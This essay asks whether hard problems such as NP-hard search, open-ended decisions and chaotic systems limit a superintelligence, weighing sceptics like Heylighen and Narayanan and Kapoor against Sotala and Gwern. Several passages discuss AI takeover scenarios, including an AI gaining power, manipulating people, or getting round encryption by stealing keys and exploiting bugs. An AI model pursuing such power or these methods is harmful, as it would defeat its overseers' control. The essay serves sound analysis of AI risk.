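# Whether hard real-world problems limit what a superintelligent AI could achieve

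## The argument that hard problems limit superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the worry about AI catastrophe rests on the expectation that such a system could out-plan governments, make money at will, persuade people to do what it wants, and eventually take control of the world from its makers. A number of writers doubt that intelligence would help much with the problems an agent would have to solve to gain power, though most of them grant that machines may become very intelligent. The dispute is about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves in the world for a given increase in its ability to think.

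Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns for most decisions, because the reliable information to reason from runs out. He grants that more computing power greatly improves performance at theorem proving, coding and chess. Most decisions, though, concern societies, people, markets, ecosystems or the weather. The future behaviour of these systems is uncertain because they involve chance, their effects are not proportional to their causes, their parts depend on one another, observers see only some of what is going on, and new disturbances keep arriving. In one of his examples, crime statistics and socio-economic data may show roughly when and where crimes are likely, but no system could use them to work out who will commit which crime at which moment, since nobody has reliable data on the passing feelings and circumstances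 that make the difference.

He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to rewrite its own programs could make itself enormously intelligent. He accepts that rewriting may well make the software more efficient, but argues that a system that works only on itself cannot understand the outside world much better than the data in its memory permit. Learning more requires observing, testing and measuring the world, which he thinks humans do best by working together with the help of AI and instruments. He therefore considers computation alone unlikely to confer the "near-omniscient power assumed in existential-risk scenarios".

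That conclusion is modest. An AI with money, robots and human helpers would have more than computation, and an agent can be far from omniscient and still be far better than people at getting what it wants. Heylighen allows that neural networks may find knowledge that humans have missed, such as the molecular factors behind different cancers, provided the data are good. He also bases most of his case against AI catastrophe on other grounds, chiefly that language models have no drives of their own, and that an agent bent on maximising one goal would face too many possibilities to consider (the frame problem). His evidence for diminishing returns is thin. He cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did worse than humans on open-ended research questions, but presents it only as an initial indication. He also notes that AI has so far changed employment less than many people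 predicted. Both findings concern the AI of the mid-2020s, while the argument is about much stronger AI.

Heylighen does not number his steps. Written out so that a critic can attack each one separately, the argument that he and others make runs roughly as follows:

1. To gain power, an agent must succeed at real-world problems such as forecasting, investing, persuading and planning.
2. These problems are open-ended, unstable or short of evidence.
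3. Problems of that sort have low ceilings: even the best possible performance is not very good.
4. Humans are already near those ceilings.
5. So intelligence beyond the human level brings little extra power.

Unlike premises 1 to 3, which are about the world, premise 4 compares what people achieve with what any agent could achieve, so nobody can establish it by studying weather or markets alone. Heylighen spends nearly all his effort on premises 2 and 3, which are also the easier ones to believe.

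### Ceiling and headroom

The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance any agent could reach with the information and resources available. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. Headroom can be zero because people already perform perfectly or because no agent can do better than chance. In tic-tac-toe, an attentive adult can always get at least a draw, so a superintelligence would draw every game against a careful opponent. Any rule for calling a fair coin toss, however ingenious, is right half the time on average.

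Most interesting tasks lie between these. Suppose a coin lands heads on 60% of tosses. A player who always calls heads is right 60% of the time, and no one can do better. The remaining 40% is *irreducible uncertainty*, the part that no available evidence or reasoning can remove. Another player notices the bias and tries to match it by calling heads at random on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest. This player is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of tosses. Pure chance would give 50%, so even though the game is mostly luck and the best possible score is low, the second player has gained only two of the ten percentage points available.

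A low ceiling therefore doesn't establish how close anyone is to it. Premise 3 implies premise 4 only where the ceiling is at chance level, as with the fair coin. Premise 4 would be enough without premise 3, as tic-tac-toe shows. The argument depends on the gap between current performance and the ceiling, and proof that a field is very noisy is only part of the case that this gap is small.

The limit also depends on the information available. Someone who could measure a coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might predict tosses correctly more than half the time. Heylighen's point about crime holds for an agent with today's crime statistics, but might fail for one with everybody's phone records.

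### Well-structured and open-ended problems

Premise 2 leans on a distinction that Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, examined half a century ago. A *well-structured problem* has fixed rules, a clear goal and quick checks of success. In an *open-ended problem* nobody has fixed in advance the options, the relevant facts or the measure of success. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, used the term "ill structured" for this, and listed six conditions that people had proposed for a problem to count as well structured:

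- There is a definite test of a solution, which a machine could apply.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- The solver can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
- The solver can also represent any knowledge that it may pick up along the way.
- If the problem involves acting on the external world, the solver's model reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
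- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. The architect starts without a definite test for a good design. Possible forms include domes, arches and A-frames, and possible materials include marble, ice and camel hides. However long the list, the architect may find a new option halfway through the work. Drawings and models only partly predict how the finished building will turn out. Frank Lloyd Wright presumably did not intend his roofs to leak, but they often did, and no one foresaw how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

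Simon's analysis so far fits the view that hard problems limit superintelligence, but he also argued that chess and theorem proving fail some of the conditions. A chess position has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it, so players and programs use rough estimates of how good a position is, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. A mathematician stuck on a proof may borrow an analogy from a different theorem or represent the problem differently, using resources that nobody specified beforehand. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the solver's power, since a computation that is practical for one solver can be far beyond another. He saw no reason to think that AI would need new, unknown kinds of processes to handle ill-structured problems.

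If Simon was right, whether a problem is open-ended depends partly on the solver, so premise 2 is not purely a claim about the world. In 1973 Simon described the ability of the best chess programs as modest. Later programs surpassed every human player, although the rules of chess had not changed. But greater computing power does not help equally with all six conditions. An accurate model of the external world requires knowledge as well as calculation. Without data on the air and the façade, a solver cannot work out how one will affect the other, however much computing power it has.

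Simon is better known for *bounded rationality*, the view that real agents have limited time, information and computing power, so they settle for choices that are good enough. He developed it in opposition to the mainstream economics of his day. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), opens with Alfred Marshall's claim that economics is a psychological science, and Simon thought that mainstream economists had the psychology wrong. They assumed that people calculate costs and benefits almost instantly. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Herbert Alexander Simon* says he thought people cannot do this because finding out about the alternatives is costly and the consequences of many possible decisions are unknowable. People therefore "satisfice", a word he coined for taking an option that is good enough and ending the search.

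The bounds also apply to machines. In the 1973 paper, Simon contrasted the idealised problem, posed to a solver of unlimited power, with the actual problem faced by a solver whose capacities are limited "even if large". A superintelligence would be the second kind of solver, and it too would have to settle for solutions that are good enough.

Bounded rationality counts against premise 4. If people stop searching because it takes a lot of time and effort, they leave better options unfound, and an agent that can search with less effort will find some of them. Only the other reason, that some consequences are unknowable, limits every agent alike. How much of the human shortfall comes from each is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between fields.

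### The claim that humans are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on whom Heylighen draws, state premise 4 most boldly. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because firms have to build applications and people and institutions are slow to change how they work. They regard "superintelligence", as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea, and prefer to discuss capability and power, where power is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful, thanks to accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely,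 but argue that this need not lead to dangerous power, because people can act to stop capable systems from acquiring it.

They think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks on which AI can far outperform humans, as it does in chess, where humans are limited mainly by speed. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance in the phenomenon itself, and write that "human performance is essentially near that limit". For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

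The comparison is with trained humans, preferably in teams, who may have simple automated tools. The person must be persuaded to make a serious sacrifice, so experiments in which people merely change their minds about a claim, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, do not count for much. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as limited patience or poor calibration (confidence that does not match how often a person is right).

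These predictions are fairly testable, but they are not measurements. The two writers describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they don't estimate the irreducible error in either field. Elsewhere in the essay, they deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. That comparison almost by definition leaves AI no room to outperform people. It is also the wrong comparison for a takeover scenario, because the people opposing the AI may have no equally strong AI that they can trust.

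An older argument is that additional intelligence is of limited benefit past a certain point because the world is so unpredictable. Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes this argument to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). In Sotala's summary, an agent would need exponentially more resources to evaluate a vastly growing number of possibilities, and its errors would accumulate the further ahead it looked, as they do in weather forecasting.

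In *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides for a memorial meeting at Cambridge, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares the promises of superintelligence in 2025 with those of perpetual-motion cars in 1925, and asks whether the same fundamental impossibility underlies both. The second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, but Lawrence does not claim to have found a comparable law for intelligence. His essay *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) starts from Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows every force and position in the universe and computes the future from them. Such prediction requires laws, data and computation. Lawrence asks whether a proof that any of these is irreducible would amount to an impossibility theorem for demon-like intelligences, and says he does not know. Even that theorem would show only that perfect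 prediction is impossible, and a superintelligence could fall well short of perfect prediction while still far surpassing any human forecaster.

### Sotala's reply

Sotala raised essentially this objection in 2017. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that this does not mean humans are particularly close to them, or that an AI would need a long time to pass from below the human level to above it. He can therefore grant the first three premises of the numbered argument and reject the fourth. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals, and asks how much better than humans an AI could become at learning to make such predictions from small amounts of data.

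Some human experts probably perform badly because their problems leave little room for anyone to do better. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which puts weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions that perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stock brokers among those that perform badly. Sotala also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who judged in 2009 that experts have practically no stable cues to learn from when predicting the future value of individual stocks or long-term political events.

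But experts can also do badly because they get no feedback. An intelligence analyst may face a different kind of case each time and never find out whether the last judgement was correct. Such a person stays bad at the job even if the ceiling is high. Weather forecasters, by contrast, make the same sort of prediction over and over and soon learn whether it came true, and they have become good at forecasting a system that nobody can predict far ahead. Poor results therefore tell us little about headroom until we know the reason for them. (An AI in the analyst's chair would go without feedback too, so headroom on paper is no guarantee that it would do better.)

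Kahneman and Klein also acknowledged that skill can still help in a highly uncertain field, such as poker or warfare, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. The warfare example counts against the hope that uncertainty will keep a hostile AI harmless.

Sotala's reply rebuts an inference but does not measure how far AI could surpass the best humans. He offers some evidence that people can improve at open-ended prediction, mainly from superforecasters, volunteers who predicted world events better than the other participants in a large forecasting contest. But the gap between good forecasters and average ones is only a hint of how much better than the good ones an AI might be. He concludes, with suitable caution, that AI could probably improve on human intelligence by a substantial margin, and that one cannot rule out its gaining significant real-world capabilities in a relatively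 short time.

Others on his side of the dispute are less guarded. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that results from computational complexity theory don't rule out dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a superintelligence to become capable of killing everyone. One can also grant premise 4 without accepting the conclusion, because an agent with a slight but repeatable advantage may be able to use it often enough for the gains to add up.

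## Problems with too many possibilities to search

An agent that plans ahead has to compare courses of action, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With b options at each step, there are bᵈ possible plans of d steps, so ten options per step give a million six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. Because of this growth, called *combinatorial explosion*, even a large increase in computing power may let an agent plan only a few steps further ahead. Several writers have used this to argue that there are limits to how powerful AI can become.

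Suppose an agent has b options at each step and just enough computing power to examine all bᵈ plans of d steps. With C times as much computing power, it can examine C × bᵈ plans. If this lets it search x steps further, then bᵈ⁺ˣ = C × bᵈ, so bˣ = C and x = log C / log b. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds the same small number of steps, however deep the search already goes.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A machine with a million times the computing power can therefore look about two moves further ahead for each side (log 1,000,000 / log 35 ≈ 3.9 turns in total).

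Programs do much better by skipping most of the possibilities. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If one of Black's replies wins White's queen, White can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies. Alpha-beta pruning uses this shortcut and still picks a move as good as the one a full search would pick. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that a program that looks at the best moves first needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. This reduces the effective number of moves to consider at each turn from 35 to about 6, so the program can search twice as deep with the same computing power. Real programs have to estimate which moves are best, but they do it well enough to get much of the benefit. For a program that could search five moves ahead, perfect pruning would add another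 five, which is more than it would gain from a millionfold increase in computing power.

### Provably hard problems

Some problems seem to resist every clever method of this kind. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The travelling salesman problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would provide efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient methods, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. In computer science, "intractable" usually means lacking any efficient method in this sense.

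Such problems are common. The online essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* lists packing a suitcase under a weight limit, seating wedding guests and timetabling exams, and predicts that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them.

Planning under uncertainty is closer to what an AI would need to do to gain power, and it is at least as hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that an efficient method for finding the best plan exists if the agent has a complete list of the world's possible states and always knows which one the world is in. If the agent gets only partial clues about the current state, finding the best plan is NP-hard and probably worse, even over a limited number of steps. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm, however long it runs, can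 decide in every case whether some plan has a better chance of success than a given threshold.

Bayesian inference, which means calculating how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, is also hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in a network of interdependent facts is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. On standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee an error of less than 0.5 in every network, so none can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always answering 0.5.

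So no agent can be an ideal planner and reasoner in every possible world. But these theorems are about guarantees that hold for every instance of a problem, including the hardest, as the instances grow without limit. They do not establish the difficulty of the instances an agent actually meets.

### The frame problem

These theorems also assume that somebody has already listed the relevant facts and options. An agent in the real world has to work out which facts are relevant, and this is called the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for the narrower problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every such fact. For example, painting a wall does not move the furniture or change the date. Heylighen uses the term more broadly, for the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter.

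Heylighen gives the example of a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, which allows 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. In his other example, a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Language models still write such answers routinely. Heylighen attributes this to training on human writing, which teaches them which continuations are plausible, so they don't have to search the rest. He thinks they absorb human values in the same way, as part of learning what is relevant.

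Heylighen then argues that an AI built to maximise a single quantity, such as the number of paperclips, would lose this guidance and face the explosion of possibilities again. To eliminate every obstacle to its plan, it would have to compile an endless list of threats, such as hurricanes, termites, software bugs and sunspots, and find a strategy against each. The strategies would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces the problem of rust. He concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could finish the task.

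Heylighen's argument is surely right about eliminating *every* obstacle, but a dangerous AI would only have to deal with enough of them, and it could settle for good-enough solutions as everybody else does. An agent with a single fixed goal can also have a good sense of what is relevant. Chess programs are built only to get the best result in the game, and they avoid the explosion of possibilities because they have good estimates of which moves deserve attention. Heylighen could answer that chess is a tiny closed world, and he does say that heuristics (rules of thumb for cutting down a search) tend not to carry over from one kind of problem to another. But by his own account, language models have learned what is relevant across most of what people write about. He needs a further argument that an AI could not use that knowledge to pursue a goal people dislike.

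### Naam's argument from chemistry and Felten's from chess

The novelist Ramez Naam cited the difficulty of search as a reason to doubt that an AI could rapidly make itself superintelligent. His argument, quoted at length in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, starts from computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet predicting the behaviour of molecules remains hard. The computation required grows with the square of the system's size (N²) for even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, and exponentially for exact calculations.

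Naam suggests that designing a mind may be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the target intelligence, designers twice as intelligent can design a mind only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as before. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it would then produce a successor about 70% as intelligent as itself. In a second post, he presents a reader's spreadsheet that starts with a mind of intelligence 1 building a mind of intelligence 2 and continues through later generations. Under almost any non-linear difficulty, the gains shrink and the series approaches a limit.

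Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, praises both posts but compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose inputs nobody knows precisely enough to settle it. The exponent in Naam's argument is similarly uncertain. With a trillion times more computing power, an N² method can handle a system a million times larger. If the computation required grows as N⁷, as it does for a method chemists often use as a benchmark of accuracy, the system can be about 50 times larger. If the computation doubles with every particle, the system can have only about 40 more particles. Nobody knows which of these growth rates, if any, applies to designing a mind.

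Gwern also objects that the 70% figure makes no sense, since an AI could always copy itself and get a successor as intelligent as itself. Successive minds can also approach a limit far above the intelligence of the first. If a mind's ability to design others is proportional to its intelligence, the spreadsheet's assumptions with squared difficulty give intelligences of 1, 2, 2.8 and 3.4, levelling off at 4. How reassuring this is depends on what a mind four times as intelligent as its first designer could do. The calculation also holds hardware fixed, as Naam acknowledges.

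Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a more careful argument against the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plots the Elo ratings of chess programs. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the points in their games. From the 1980s to the late 2010s, computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially, while the ratings climbed along a nearly straight line. The formula for lookahead predicts this pattern if each extra move of depth adds a similar number of rating points. Felten argues that if designing better machines is like chess, self-improvement would make intelligence grow barely faster than linearly. He finds this "very plausible" but does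 not claim to know it.

Some readers replied that a different scale would turn the straight line into an exponential curve. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agrees that anyone can rescale any measure, but defends Elo as the natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI. He adds that progress must soon level off anyway, since nobody can play better than perfectly, and cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3600.

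Regan's estimate makes chess one of the few fields where the room for improvement above human performance has been quantified. Gwern gives the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, as about 2882. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would score less than 2% of the points against a player rated 3600. This figure is rough, because humans and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. The returns to computing power did diminish, as Felten says, but the programs still went from losing to masters to beating the world champion almost every time. His argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion, but it gives little support to the claim that humans are near the limit. In another post in the series, on Freedom to Tinker (2018), he also allows that doing one task better may multiply the gains in others.

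### Gwern's reply

Gwern sets out the complexity argument as a chain. Most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, such tasks are solvable only when they are small, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals and gains only slightly more. He rejects every link. (His case against the last one, that small advantages can have large payoffs, does not depend on how large a problem an agent can solve.)

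His first objection is that worst cases are not typical cases, and the travelling salesman problem supports this. The Washington Post once said that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, but that would be true only if the laptop had to try the routes one by one. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found the shortest possible walk over 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. For a tour of 81,998 Korean bars, the number of possible routes is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The team found the shortest tour and proved that no other order of stops would save even a second. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, Cook accepts that if P ≠ NP, no method can perform well as the number of cities goes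 to infinity, but he disputes the popular inference that realistic examples are therefore out of reach.

Most of the effort on the Korean tour went into the proof. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that within an hour of receiving the data, Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in heuristics for the problem, had reported a tour less than 0.1% longer than the optimum. By the next day he had an optimal tour, though nobody yet knew it was optimal. Proving it took until March 2025 and the equivalent of about 44 years on a single processor, but an agent that only wants a good route doesn't need the proof.

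Gwern's example is finding the shortest tour of 1,904,711 places across the world. By 2007, researchers had found a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best tour known as of October 2025 is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. The optimum is still unknown, so the true gap may be smaller. Work since June 2003 has shortened the best known tour by less than 0.04%.

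This example shows that an NP-hard problem can have very good solutions. A superintelligence could add little here, since no tour can be more than 0.0471% shorter than the existing one. Sceptics could therefore also cite the example in support of their view.

Protein structure is a better example for Gwern, who mentions it only in passing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into one particular shape out of an astronomical number of possible ones. Finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models, and Naam counted some protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival in a blind test, with a typical error of about the width of an atom. Instead of searching through all the shapes, it drew on its training on well over 100,000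 structures determined in the laboratory and compared each protein with related ones from other species. Natural proteins are also much easier than the worst case, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably. Scientists had tried for decades to predict structures from sequences and had done much worse, so there was plenty of room to improve on what people had managed, even though the problem is NP-hard.

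Chemists have similarly worked around the hardness of their equations. The Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry* (2025) recalls that in 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac declared that the basic laws of chemistry were known but led to equations too complicated to solve exactly. He also called for practical approximations, which tens of thousands of research chemists now use routinely, according to Physics Today's *Chemistry on the computer*. By 2011, a chemistry blog at Imperial College London described calculations on about 250 atoms as almost routine, and estimated that most discrete molecules chemists care about are no larger. Chemists get a great deal of use from these inexact answers, though Naam is right that chemistry is still hard.

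Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty while one of them runs a thousand times faster. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems efficiently, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours. Raw speed helps less than the better heuristics Aaronson describes. If the computation for a search grows as bᵈ, where b is the number of options at each step and d is the number of steps, a thousandfold speed advantage adds only log 1,000 / log b steps, or about two moves in unpruned chess. Speed helps much more when the computation grows as N², where N is the size of the problem.

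Finally, an agent can change the problem. A self-driving car that sees less well than a human driver can carry laser sensors, and a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always work out their location. Encryption is perhaps the strongest example, because cryptographers design it to give a searcher no clues. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and no amount of intelligence makes it practical to try them all. But according to Gwern, the documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency got round encryption by tampering with computers during delivery, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. An AI that could not break a cipher might well use the same methods.

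### When approximation fails

Some problems remain intractable even when an approximate answer would do. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij make this case in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), addressing cognitive scientists who think that the mind performs Bayesian inference. When critics object that such inference is intractable, these scientists often reply that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point to proofs, such as Dagum and Luby's, that the approximation is intractable too. An approximate method can always be stopped early, but then nothing guarantees that its answer is close to the right one. They argue that anyone who claims an approximation is feasible has to say what restriction on the problems makes it so.

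The travelling salesman problem illustrates their point. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, no efficient method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. On a real globe, going straight from one place to another is never longer than going via a third, so an efficient method can guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Gwern's example works as well as it does partly because distances on the Earth's surface are so regular.

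This weakens any claim that a superintelligence could approximate its way through every problem. Gwern's argument relies on a weaker claim. An agent competing with humans needs only better answers than theirs most of the time, not a guarantee, and the proofs do not show that it would fail to find them. The proofs also apply to human brains. People draw conclusions quickly, so either the problems of daily life have some helpful structure or people's conclusions are often far from the ideal. In the first case, a machine could exploit the structure too. In the second, it is unknown how much closer to the ideal any feasible agent could get. Neither case gives a reason to think that humans are already near the limit of what is achievable.

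### What makes heuristics work

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates how structure in a problem can shorten the search for a solution. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 attempts on average.

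The clicks help because they show partial success, and because the right setting for one dial does not depend on the others. Heuristics need weaker forms of the same two conditions: a better-than-chance way to tell whether a step leads in the right direction, and parts of the problem that do not all depend tightly on one another. Heuristics learned from experience also need new cases to resemble old ones. Predicting protein structure met all three conditions to some extent, while breaking a well-made cipher meets none of them.

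Open-ended problems differ in how easily they can be divided into parts and how much feedback they give along the way. A company can leave its factory and its advertising to different people, and can get occasional feedback by testing a product in one town before selling it everywhere. A government deciding whether to go to war gets hardly any feedback, and everything it does affects everything else. Rivals make a problem harder because they change it while the agent is working on it and try to create false signs of progress. However, language models find useful answers among 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, on subjects that nobody has reduced to fixed rules, so much open-ended work must contain patterns that a machine can learn.

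The size of the search space is a poor guide to how far an AI could surpass people. A more intelligent agent may notice faint clues, missed by people, that part of a solution is correct, and may find a way to divide a problem that looked indivisible. But if a problem gives no clues about partial solutions, greater intelligence can't reveal any.

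## Unstable systems and the limits of prediction

Even an agent with enough computing power to compare every plan would still have to predict each plan's results. This is difficult in some systems because they magnify small errors. The online essay *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* quotes an estimate that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball bounces off a round bumper. The ball is about 27 millimetres wide, so someone who knows its position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after four bounces. Knowing the position to within the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, would extend this to about a dozen bounces.

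Pinball is a *chaotic system*, one in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Chaos would limit even an agent with infinite computing power, because the prediction errors come from not knowing the starting state exactly.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the present state is wrong by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly δ × e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the error at which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. The error reaches Δ at the time T for which δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

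T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

This time T is the *prediction horizon*. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more precise extend the horizon by ln 1,000 / 0.35, or about 20 days. Extending it by another 20 days requires measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), an AI conference paper, uses this logarithm to argue that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. One of its examples is a number that changes at every step by the rule "square it and subtract 1.9". If the starting value is off by one part in ten billion, the forecast fails after 49 steps. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extends the forecast to 74 steps. Even measuring to the smallest length that physics allows would extend it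 to only about three times the length of the first forecast.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much better a superintelligence could do. Before the horizon, the error at any given time is proportional to the starting error δ, so a forecaster whose starting error is a thousand times smaller than a rival's stays a thousand times more accurate until the rival's forecast becomes useless. The horizon may also be very long. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in the planets' positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

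### Lorenz's limit

Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist whose three-equation model of 1963 made chaos famous, argued in 1969 that shrinking δ cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, even though the formula seems to allow it. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double in about three days, while errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. The small errors also spread upwards into the larger patterns. Each improvement in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, because the remaining errors are in finer details, where errors grow faster (in the formula, λ rises as δ shrinks).

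Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. If each halving of the boxes brings in details whose errors grow twice as fast, the first halving adds 3.5 days to the forecast, the next 1.75 days, and so on. The forecast range can't exceed 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, however small the boxes become. In Lorenz's own calculations, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

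This is an argument from a simplified model. It requires enough of the atmosphere's energy to be in small-scale motion, and Palmer notes that nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid flow behave this way. Chaos theory alone also doesn't give the famous two-week figure. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability is eventually lost, but doesn't determine how fast. The figure came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Durran and Gingrich (2014) added that errors in large-scale patterns may often spoil regional forecasts before errors from the smallest scales do. Better measurements of those patterns would help reduce the large-scale errors.

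### Provably low ceilings

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos sets a low limit on how well any agent can do some tasks. They imagine a superintelligence limited only by the laws of physics, so whatever it cannot do, no real AI can do either. Its measurements are still approximate. Better instruments can reduce some of the errors, but quantum mechanics guarantees a little uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and a chaotic system can quickly magnify this to visible size. They conclude that provably chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

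Heninger and Johnson add that an agent may be able to predict a chaotic system's statistics even when it cannot predict the system's path. With the rule "square it and subtract 1.9", nobody can say where the number will be after a thousand steps, but it will be between −2 and 2, and a computer can estimate how often it visits each part of that range. Similarly, no one knows whether it will rain in London on a given day ten years from now, but the chance of rain at that time of year is well known. They think a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such regularities.

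In some systems even the statistics are unpredictable. Chaos can be *non-stationary*, meaning that the system's typical behaviour changes unpredictably. It can also be *multistable*, meaning that the system can settle into quite different behaviours depending on how it starts. A long record of the past is then a poor guide to the future. Some patterns may persist, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy divides between large and small eddies, but they are hard to find and do not restore the lost detail.

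Heninger and Johnson's claim that the path of a chaotic system can't be predicted beyond a certain horizon is well supported, but it is less clear how much an agent needs such predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that a capable AI would simply make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. It might also control a system that it can't predict, or stay out of the chaotic part, as good pinball players do. Human behaviour is a particularly uncertain case. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can be chaotic, and suggest that this could make people harder to manipulate, but whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is unknown. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from their research group, AI Impacts, calls the claim that people are unpredictable in every respect "clearly false".

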